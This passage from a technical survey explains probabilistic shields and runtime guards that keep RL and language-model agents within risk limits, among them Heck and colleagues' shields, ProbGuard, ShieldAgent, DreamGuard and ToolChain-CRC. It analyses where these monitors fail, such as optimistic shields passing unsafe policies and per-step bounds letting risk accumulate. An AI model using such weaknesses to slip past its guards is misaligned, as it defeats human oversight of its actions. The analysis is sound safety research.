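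In this example, a shield that never interferes with a safe policy cannot enforce the limit. When an agent in the left room is about to press red, the shield has to allow it, because the agent may be following the safe policy of pressing red in the left room and green in the right. The shield has to allow red in the right room for the same reason. It therefore never blocks an agent that presses red in both rooms, and that agent always fails.

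The same argument works for any other limit if the designer adjusts the probabilities. For a limit of 0.1, the start could lead directly to failure with probability 0.05, to each room with probability 0.05, and otherwise to safety. Pressing red in one room gives a total risk of 0.10, and pressing it in both gives 0.15.

This is again because the limit covers all the branches, and an agent's actions in the left room don't show what it would have done in the right one. A more powerful shield would have the same problem, as would a guard that checks a language model's actions one run at a time. If the designer has the whole policy in advance, a model checker can determine whether it stays within the limit, but a shield has to work for any policy.

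The problem doesn't arise with a limit of zero, because any risky action is then unacceptable whatever happens elsewhere. It also doesn't arise for the robot at the crossing, which has a real decision only in the narrow state. In Heck and colleagues' framework, the shield receives the agent's probability for each action, not just the action it picks. With a limit of 0.05, the shield can allow any policy that squeezes on up to 51% of visits to the narrow state and correct any that squeezes more often, which enforces the limit without changing any safe policy.

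### Incurred risk and incurred safety

When there are several decisions, a shield needs an assumption about the branches it can't observe. Heck and colleagues define one shield that assumes the best case and another that assumes the worst. Both use the lowest and highest failure probabilities any policy could have from a state s, written x_min(s) and x_max(s) in the section on model checking.

Let d be the agent's choice in state s, given as a probability for each action. Let q_min(s,d) be the failure probability if the agent makes that choice and then acts as safely as possible, and q_max(s,d) the failure probability if it then acts as dangerously as possible. Then

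incurred risk = Σ p(h) · [q_min(s,d) − x_min(s)]

incurred safety = Σ p(h) · [x_max(s) − q_max(s,d)].

Each sum covers the choices made along the current path, including the one the agent is now proposing. Each choice is weighted by p(h), the probability of reaching the point where it is made. Incurred risk measures how much danger the agent has added compared with the safest policy, and incurred safety measures how much it has removed compared with the most dangerous one.

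The *optimistic shield* allows a choice if

incurred risk ≤ Δ − x_min(s0),

and the *pessimistic shield* allows it if

incurred safety ≥ x_max(s0) − Δ.

If a choice doesn't pass, both shields restrict the agent to the safest actions in that state. Heck and colleagues compare the optimistic shield to presuming the agent innocent until proven guilty, and the pessimistic shield to the reverse.

Suppose the limit in the three-step example is 0.2, and the agent tosses a fair coin at the first step to choose between the shortcut and the detour. The lowest possible risk from the start is 0.1 and the highest is 0.271. If the agent is as safe as possible after the toss, its total risk is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145. The incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045, which is less than 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the optimistic shield allows the toss. If the agent is as dangerous as possible after the toss, its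 total risk is 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305. The incurred safety is 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405, which is less than 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so the pessimistic shield blocks the toss.

Both answers are reasonable, because the toss is acceptable only if the agent is careful at the second step. But the optimistic shield doesn't then require that care. Suppose the agent always proposes the second shortcut. If it took the first shortcut, it has reached the second step with probability 0.45, so the new choice adds 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0405, bringing the incurred risk to 0.0855. If it took the detour, the new choice adds 0.045, bringing the incurred risk to 0.09. Both totals are below 0.1, so the shield allows the second shortcut on either path, and the policy fails with probability 0.2305.

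The pessimistic shield forces the agent to take the first detour, which gives it an incurred safety of 0.081. That is above the required 0.071, so the shield then allows the second shortcut. The total risk is 0.19.

The two shields err in opposite directions because each adds up only one path. The policy's true failure probability is x_min(s0) plus the incurred-risk terms from all paths, which in the example is 0.1 + 0.045 + 0.0405 + 0.045 = 0.2305. None of the terms is negative, so the total for a single path can be below the true probability but never above it. The optimistic shield therefore never blocks a safe policy, but it may allow an unsafe one.

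Similarly, one path can only understate how much safety the agent has gained, so once incurred safety reaches the required level on one path, the whole policy must be within the limit. The pessimistic shield therefore always enforces the limit, but it may also block safe policies.

The optimistic shield can fail badly when there are many unlikely branches. Suppose an agent enters one of 100 rooms with equal probability, each with a red and a green button, and the risk limit is 0.01. Pressing red in any one room has an incurred risk of 0.01, so the shield allows it in every room, and an agent that always presses red is certain to fail. Sequence execution risk has the opposite weakness, since it would reject the red button even in a room that almost no run reaches.

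A shield could also keep the sequence failure probability of every safe history within the limit, which is enough to keep the whole policy within it, as shown earlier. In the three-step example, this rule would let the agent take either shortcut, for a sequence failure probability of 0.19, but would block the second if the agent had already taken the first. The shield would have to leave enough of the limit for the unavoidable third step. This rule is less strict than the pessimistic shield, which never allows the first shortcut, but it would still block red in both rooms of the five-state example.

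### Saturated shields

In the five-state example, the pessimistic shield blocks the red button in both rooms, which is stricter than necessary. A shield could safely allow red in either room if it blocked red in the other. It could also allow the agent to press red with probability up to p in the left room and up to 1 − p in the right, for any p from 0 to 1.

Heck and colleagues call a shield *saturated* if it enforces the limit but would no longer do so if it allowed any additional policy. A problem may have many saturated shields, none more permissive than the others, so the designer has to decide which risks are worth allowing.

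Every saturated shield allows whatever the pessimistic shield allows. The optimistic shield goes wrong because it allows any choice that at least one saturated shield allows. In the two-room example, it allows the left room because one saturated shield does, and the right room because another does.

A saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit, but the general proof doesn't show how to find one. Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that get closer to saturation as they process more data and enforce the limit at every stage.

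One algorithm for building a shield starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and a log of histories, each with the choice the agent made next. It tentatively adds the first logged choice, along with the earlier choices that led to it, to what the shield allows. It then calculates the highest failure probability of any policy the shield would now permit. If that probability is within the limit, the choice stays. Otherwise, the algorithm discards it and goes on to the next entry.

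In the two-room example, suppose the log contains red in the left room, followed by red in the right. Adding the first to the allowed choices gives a worst case of 0.5, so the shield keeps it. Adding the second would raise the worst case to 1, so the shield still blocks it. If the order were reversed, the shield would allow red only in the right room. Allowing an unimportant choice early in the log can therefore leave too little room under the risk limit for a more valuable one later. Heck and colleagues suggest using another shield to filter the early entries.

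### Updating the shield during use

The same method works without a log collected in advance. In the first episode, this online shield allows only the safest actions. After each episode, it checks the choices the agent proposed and adds those it can safely allow. So it blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, even if allowing it would stay well within the limit.

Updating the shield at every step would let acceptable choices through immediately, but it can break the guarantee even though every shield produced along the way is safe. Suppose the shield initially allows only green buttons, and the agent always tries to press red. If chance sends the agent to the left room, the shield checks red there, finds a worst-case failure probability of 0.5, and allows it. If chance sends the agent to the right room, the shield does the same calculation for that room and allows red there,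 so the agent fails in either case.

The shield that allows red in the left room is safe because it would have blocked red in the right room. If the shield changes during the run, after the room has been chosen at random, nothing guarantees that it would have blocked red in the right room. Updating the shield between episodes avoids this problem because its decisions for both rooms are then fixed before the episode begins.

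### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a small corridor with a pit, two drone delivery tasks and a power-management task, in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out. For each task, they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent that had learned to prefer safe actions, and an agent that chose actions at random.

The next table shows the greedy agent's results in the power-management task. The first figure is the failure probability, and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

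| Shield | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| Safest actions only | 0 (77%) | 0 (77%) | 0 (77%) |
| Additive local test | 0.479 (about 100%) | 0.479 (about 100%) | 0.479 (about 100%) |
| Built during use | 0.010 (79%) | 0.047 (84%) | 0.062 (87%) |
| Built from a log | 0.010 (79%) | 0.050 (85%) | 0.097 (91%) |
| Built from a log, no memory | 0.009 (79%) | 0.044 (84%) | 0.155 (92%) |

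The additive local test had no effect on the risk. The shields built from data kept the risk within every limit and allowed more actions than the shield that permits only the safest ones.

The figures for the shield built during use aren't directly comparable with the others. They come from simulated 50-step episodes, while the others come from model checking and apparently cover runs of any length. In the same kind of simulation, the optimistic shield allowed almost every action and the agent failed in about 16.5% of episodes. This suggests that the unshielded agent's risk over 50 steps is far below 0.479. The shield built from a log is better evidence because its risk comes from the same kind of calculation as the 0.479.

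In other tasks, the additive test was often either as strict as allowing only the safest actions or as lax as having no shield. In the corridor with a limit of 0.1, it allowed 2% of the greedy agent's choices, while the shield built during use allowed 20% and stayed within the limit. Sometimes the test did well. In the larger drone task with a limit of 0.2, it allowed 92% of the greedy agent's choices at a risk of 0.139, compared with 74% for the shield built from a log. But the test doesn't guarantee such a result, and the designer can't tell in advance whether it will be too strict, too lax or about right.

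The optimistic shield does not guarantee safety, and the greedy agent using it failed in 58.6% of simulated episodes in the same drone task with the same limit. The pessimistic shield was safe but almost as strict as allowing only the safest actions.

Shields built from data can also restrict an agent that doesn't need one. In the smaller drone task, the timid agent had a failure probability of 0.014 without a shield, well below a limit of 0.05. The shield built during use still blocked 19% of its choices, and the one built from a million logged steps blocked about 15%. This is probably because many of the agent's possible histories hadn't yet appeared in the data, and the shield allows only the safest actions after an unfamiliar history.

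Shields without memory avoid some of this problem. They treat a state the same way regardless of how the agent reached it, so they need less data to learn. In the power-management task with a limit of 0.2, the memoryless shield was the most permissive of the safe ones. But in the larger drone task, it was no better than allowing only the safest actions, because the same choice was acceptable after some histories and not after others.

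The shield built during use needed modest extra computation, handling 700 to 1,800 choices per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the shield that allows only the safest actions. All of these tests assumed that the transition probabilities were known exactly, whereas Brorholt and colleagues update their shields along with a learned model.

### Giving the agent a budget to divide

The agent can also decide in advance how to divide the permitted risk, as in the robust shield described earlier. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) takes this approach with known transition probabilities. With each action, the agent assigns a risk allowance q to every possible next state. The average of these allowances, counting failure as 1, must not exceed the current q, and no allowance may be lower than the smallest risk achievable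 from its state.

In the two-room example, the agent starts with q = 0.5. It could name 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, and then press red only on the left. It could also swap the two values and press red only on the right, or name 0.5 for both and press red half the time in either room. The agent can follow any safe policy this way, but it can't exceed the limit.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns shields that receive only the agent's choices of action. Here, the agent must also declare what it will need on each branch before one is selected at random. That declaration gives the shield information about the branches the run doesn't take.

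The number q also replaces the memory that the three-step example requires. With a limit of 0.2, an agent that takes the first shortcut and survives has q = (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.111. Always taking the second shortcut would require q to be at least 0.19, so the agent can take it only about 12% of the time. After a detour, q is still 0.2, so the agent can always take the second shortcut.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy the agent learns in this extended model meets the limit, including during training. The shield needs the smallest achievable risk for each state, or an upper bound on it, so they use interval iteration instead of ordinary value iteration. As the bounds tighten, the best policy in the extended model approaches the best safe policy in the original one, if some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

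The tests covered video streaming, several grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states, with limits from 0.001 to 0.05. In every task, the shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and earned significantly more reward than two standard methods for learning under constraints. For the strictest limits, the proof is stronger evidence than the tests. The streaming task had a limit of 0.001, but its 25,000 training steps amount to only 625 episodes. An agent with twice the permitted risk would have a 29% chance of completing all 625 without a failure.

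The agent has more to learn than with an ordinary shield, because it must choose budgets as well as actions. Training was usually only slightly slower than without a shield, but it was much slower in two tasks where the direct route to the goal was too dangerous and the agent had to find another. The shields of Alshiekh and Heck and their colleagues can be added to a policy that has already been trained. This method can't simply be added in the same way, because such a policy doesn't choose budgets.

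## Risk over action sequences in language-model agents

Most of the shields in the previous section need a list of states and the probability of every transition, and nobody has these for a language-model agent. In these agents, a language model picks an action, such as running a command or moving a robot's arm, reads the result, and picks the next action. The same instruction can lead to different actions on different runs.

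Wang and Sun (2025), in *Pro2Guard*, give the example of a household robot that picks up a metal knife, puts it in a microwave and switches the microwave on. The actions are dangerous only in combination. After the first two, the sequence failure probability and ser are both 0, because neither action could have caused a failure. Execution risk may already be high, because it covers failures that could still happen.

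A guard could prevent this accident by checking for metal just before the robot switches the microwave on. This check requires memory but not prediction. Prediction is necessary when waiting would leave no safe option, as with a car that approaches a crowded intersection too fast to stop in time.

### A Markov chain learned from past runs

Pro2Guard, which Wang and Sun have since renamed ProbGuard, estimates execution risk from recordings of the agent's earlier runs. The designer chooses yes/no questions that matter for safety, such as whether a fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. The answers at each moment of a recorded run form the state. The designer also rules out impossible states and transitions.

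The program then counts how often each state follows each other state. In the fork example, 31 of the 184 recorded moves out of the initial state led to one next state, so that transition gets a probability of about 0.17. The program also adds a small constant to the count of every valid transition, a method called Laplace smoothing, so that possible transitions that never occurred don't get a probability of zero. When data are scarce, the estimate depends mostly on this constant. With a constant of 1 and four valid next states, an unseen transition gets a probability of 0.005 if the agent has left the state 184 times, but 0.17 if it has left only twice.

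The result is a Markov chain, and the model checker PRISM computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state from each state. ProbGuard can store these probabilities in advance and look them up while the agent runs, which takes 5 to 28 milliseconds per decision for chains of up to 16 states. In the fork example, the risk is 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork is in the microwave. With a limit of 0.05, the guard intervenes then, two steps before the accident. It can stop the agent, ask the user, or tell the language model why the situation looks risky and let it reconsider.

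Wang and Sun tested the guard on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They compared it with AgentSpec, which checks actions against handwritten rules. The limits in the table are on the predicted probability of reaching an unsafe state. (The current version of the paper states them the other way round, as the lowest acceptable probability of staying safe.)

| Guard | Runs that became unsafe | Tasks completed |
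|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| AgentSpec | 19.8% | 59.4% |
| ProbGuard, stop above 0.1 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| ProbGuard, stop above 0.3 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| ProbGuard, stop above 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| ProbGuard, stop above 0.7 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| ProbGuard, reconsider above 0.1 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs, mostly by stopping the robot before it could complete any task. At limits of 0.5 and 0.7, ProbGuard did worse than AgentSpec on both safety and task completion. Letting the model reconsider was the best compromise, with fewer unsafe runs than AgentSpec but also fewer completed tasks.

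The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system, instead of a language model. With a limit of 0.3, the guard predicted the violation in all seven scenarios, between 0.8 and 39 seconds ahead. With a limit of 0.7, it predicted the violation in only one scenario, 0.35 seconds ahead.

The current version of the paper also reports false alarms on safe drives. With its thresholds converted to limits on risk, the false-alarm rate was 100% at 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and zero at 0.7. If the two sets of tests are comparable, the 0.3 limit that gave the long warnings also flagged every safe drive, and the 0.7 limit that avoided false alarms missed nearly every violation. The risks listed for one scenario, a difficult left turn, show how a low limit can flag safe drives. They were 0.42, 0.47 and 0.57 in the three states where the car was still on its way, so at a limit of 0.3 the guard would raise an alarm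 in all three.

### What ProbGuard's guarantee covers

With enough recorded runs, the probability computed from the learned chain is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. Wang and Sun calculate that they need 185 to 1,016 runs, depending on the case, for a precision of ±0.1 at 95% confidence on the property they check. Their tests used 30 runs per scenario, so the guarantee didn't apply. They acknowledge this and argue that the guard works in practice with less data.

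Even a precision of ±0.1 is too coarse for the fork example, where the estimate is 0.04 and the limit is 0.05. A precision of ±0.01 would take about 100 times as many runs.

Failures were common in the household tests, so 30 runs were enough to learn something about them. An agent that rarely fails would probably have no failures in 30 runs, which would show only that its failure probability is below about 9.5% at 95% confidence. Wang and Sun also found that smoothing made the required number of runs impractically large for driving, because the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time. They therefore dropped smoothing for driving, so a transition that never occurred in the data counts as impossible.

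More runs can't correct for a poor choice of states. Suppose an agent creates public links to folders, and one folder in ten contains a confidential file that the agent moved there earlier. If the states don't record that move, the guard gives every link a risk of 0.1 and, with a limit of 0.2, allows every leak. The guarantee covers errors in estimating the chain's probabilities and assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. Language-model agents may violate this assumption in ways that are hard to anticipate. For example, the agents that Shen and colleagues studied overlooked safety instructions from many turns earlier, so a state might also need to record how long ago the agent received an instruction.

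If the chain were exact and stopping were always safe, a limit on the remaining risk would also hold for the whole run. The risk in the first state includes every later failure, and stopping can only reduce it. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that reconsiders and continues, because the warning changes its behavior and the chain describes agents that received no warning.

Updating the language model causes the same problem on a larger scale. Old data about an MDP remain useful when the policy changes, but ProbGuard's chain leaves out actions, so its probabilities combine the agent's choices with the environment's responses. After an update, the designer must record new runs to find out which of the old probabilities still hold.

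### Scores that rank actions

Other guards produce numbers between 0 and 1 that are not probabilities of failure. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) starts with written policies instead of past runs. A language model extracts rules from documents such as company handbooks and translates them into logic. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent finds the rules for that type of action and checks the relevant facts, including those from earlier in the run.

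ShieldAgent then uses a Markov logic network to compare taking the action with not taking it. Each rule has a weight, and the probability of each option is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the rules it satisfies. For example, if acting satisfies rules with a total weight of 2 and not acting satisfies rules with a total weight of 3, their probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73. ShieldAgent allows the action only if the probability of acting minus the probability of not acting, here −0.46, is at least a threshold set by the user.

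The 0.27 measures how well the action agrees with the rules. Training adjusts the weights until the difference is positive for actions labeled safe and negative for those labeled unsafe, so its size need not reflect how often such actions cause harm. Chen and colleagues use the difference because they consider the absolute probabilities unstable.

ShieldAgent correctly classified about 90% and 92% of runs by web agents under two kinds of attack, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. Chen and colleagues also had it give feedback to a working web agent. On GitLab, a site for managing code, the share of successful tasks that complied with the policies rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so nearly half still broke a policy.

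Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, try to detect danger from the first part of a run. In their example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link. A small recurrent network in their guard keeps a fixed-size summary of the run so far and predicts how the proposed action would change it. From this prediction, the guard computes one score for immediate hazard and another, called prefix risk, for danger building up over the run.

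The network learns prefix risk from labeled runs. The label is 1 at the hazardous step and

exp(−(k − 1)/ρ)

at a step k steps before it, up to a maximum distance. All other steps get 0. The constant ρ sets how fast the label shrinks with distance. With ρ = 2, the label is 1 one step before the hazard, 0.61 two steps before and 0.37 three steps before.

A perfectly trained network would output the average label for runs that look like the current one, so its score would combine how likely a hazard is with how near it is. The score is 0.18 both when half of such runs reach a hazard three steps later (0.5 × 0.37) and when 18% reach one at the next step, although a hazard is almost three times as likely in the first case.

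The guard then combines the hazard score with two running averages of prefix risk, treating all three as independent causes of failure. If prefix risk has been 0.3 for many steps, both averages are about 0.3. With a hazard score of 0 and full weight on each term, the combined score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, because the guard counts the same evidence twice.

Lin and colleagues set the threshold from data, so the score doesn't need to be a probability. They record the highest score in each of a set of safe runs and choose a threshold that only a small share of these runs exceed. This limits false alarms on new safe runs of the same kind, but it doesn't limit how many dangerous runs the guard will miss.

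The guard was trained and calibrated on runs from SafetyDrift. On a separate test set from the same collection, it caught 96.3% of the dangerous runs, raised false alarms on 3.7% of the safe ones, and intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the hazard. Judging from these percentages, the test set probably had only 27 runs of each kind, in which case the true miss rate for dangerous runs could be as high as 19%. With the same thresholds, the false-alarm rate was 29.4% on AgentDojo, a different collection, so the calibration did not carry over to a new type of task.

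Predicting further ahead may not help either. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more heavily on predicted outcomes did not steadily improve safety and could reduce task completion and greatly increase cost. Each prediction it tested for later steps concerns a single action, not the total risk up to that point.

### A threshold calibrated on whole runs

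Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, calibrate a score for the complete run of an agent that looks up documents and calls tools. The score is

1 − ∏(1 − S_j),

which has the same form as the sequence failure probability. But S_j is a rough measure of how suspicious step j looks, such as one minus the confidence of a document search. A run with 20 steps scored at 0.05 each gets 0.64, even if such runs hardly ever fail.

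The calibration corrects for this. The designer collects n past runs, records which of them failed, and finds the highest threshold for which

(1 + number of failed runs at or below the threshold) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The guard accepts a new run if its score is at or below the threshold. Otherwise it intervenes, for example by repeating the search or asking a person. If new runs resemble the old ones, the probability that a run fails and the guard accepts it is at most α. This holds however the steps within a run depend on one another, and even if the score predicts failure poorly, although a poor predictor leads to more interventions. Strict limits require a lot of data. With α = 0.001, the guard can't accept any run until the designer has collected at least 999 runs.

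The guarantee limits accepted failures as a share of all runs, not the failure rate among accepted runs. In the hardest test, an automated pipeline answered questions from public text using fixed tools instead of a commercial language model, and the task became harder halfway through. In the harder half, 5.5% of all runs were accepted failures, which met the target of at most 8%. But the guard accepted only 13.6% of the runs and intervened on the rest, and about 40% of the accepted runs failed.

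When conditions changed in the same test, a fixed threshold on the run score let through failures in 22.9% of runs, almost three times the target. ToolChain-CRC reduced this to 5.5% by giving more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones. This weighting adds an error term to the guarantee, which the designer has to estimate. In a separate test, Opoku and Banahene put the typical error margin after such a change at 0.675, far too large to support a target of 0.08. They recommend treating a large margin as a warning to intervene more often or collect new data.

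### Combining agents and safeguards

Some systems pass a task through a chain of specialized agents, and the designer can choose which agents to use. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, assign a loss to each agent's run, such as how close a drone came to an obstacle, and define a chain's loss as the largest of its agents' losses. They look for the chain with the lowest value at risk, the loss that the chain exceeds with probability at most α.

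Their method divides α among the agents, much as Ono and Williams divide a collision limit among the steps of a path. With α = 0.10, an agent that flies through a cluttered room might get 0.08 and one that flies through an empty room 0.02. The program uses simulated runs to estimate the loss that each agent exceeds with probability equal to its share. By Boole's inequality, the chain exceeds the larger of these losses with probability at most 0.10, apart from sampling error. The program builds chains one agent at a time and tests each new agent on the outputs of the earlier ones, so the samples include the effects of one agent's bad output on the next.

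Boole's inequality doesn't require the losses to be independent, but if they are, it overstates the risk only slightly. In *Risk-Aware Agent Compositions*, the slides for the same work, Shabadi and Alur state that with enough samples and fine enough shares, the estimate is at most the (1 − α + α²/2)-quantile of the best chain's loss. For α = 0.10, the best chain's loss exceeds that quantile 9.5% of the time instead of 10%. If the same cause makes several agents fail together, the method may overstate a chain's risk and choose a worse chain.

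The result is the probability of exceeding a given loss, so it is only as useful as the definition of loss. For language models, Shabadi and Alur suggest using another language model to score invented information. Their tests used agents trained by reinforcement learning on control tasks, where a program can calculate the loss exactly.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose combining separate guarantees for three safeguards. Their example is a care robot that has to visit several patients' rooms. The first safeguard (U) checks the robot's plan against the user's instructions and the rules. The second (O) checks that the surroundings are of a kind the robot is certified for, and the third (F) controls its movements. By the chain rule of probability,

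P(safe) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O),

where each letter stands for that safeguard doing its job. This is exact even if the safeguards depend on one another, like the product of conditional survival chances for a planned path. With factors of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, the plan is safe with probability 0.941. If these were instead the separate success rates of the three safeguards, the designer could guarantee only 0.98 + 0.97 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.94.

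The two figures are so close that the choice of formula hardly matters here, but the factors are hard to estimate. The second must be estimated from runs in which the first safeguard worked, and the third from runs in which the first two safeguards worked. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the steps of an agent's run are not independent samples, which rules out the standard statistical bounds. All the factors must also be estimated again after the language model is updated. The paper is a proposal, and its numerical example uses illustrative figures.

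If all three safeguards rely on the same language model, they may fail on the same plans. The lower bound would then be too pessimistic, since the true probability of safety could be as high as 0.97. Shared failures are more dangerous when one safeguard is meant to catch what another misses. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks let through 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks.

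The product also covers only one plan, so the risk still builds up if the robot carries out many.

### Bounds for each proposed action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) considers a guard that bounds the probability of harm from each proposed action without knowing which theory of the world is correct. The guard searches for a theory that is both cautious and plausible given the data, and it can reject the action if harm is too likely under that theory.

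Like any per-step limit, this one allows risk to build up over a run. If each bound is valid given the history so far, the guard can subtract it from a risk budget for the whole run. With a budget of 0.05, an agent whose actions each have a bound of 0.001 would have to stop after 50 actions. Longer runs would need much lower bounds, which a cautious guard may rarely be able to provide.

The designer also has to decide which harm counts. If only the immediate result of an action counts, the guard lets the robot put the knife in the microwave but not switch the microwave on, which is enough to prevent the accident. The same rule lets the car keep accelerating toward the intersection until braking no longer helps. Stopping the car earlier requires a bound that includes later harm, which depends on what the agent does next. The designer then has to choose, as with Jansen and colleagues' shield,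 whether to assume the safest later behavior or the most dangerous.
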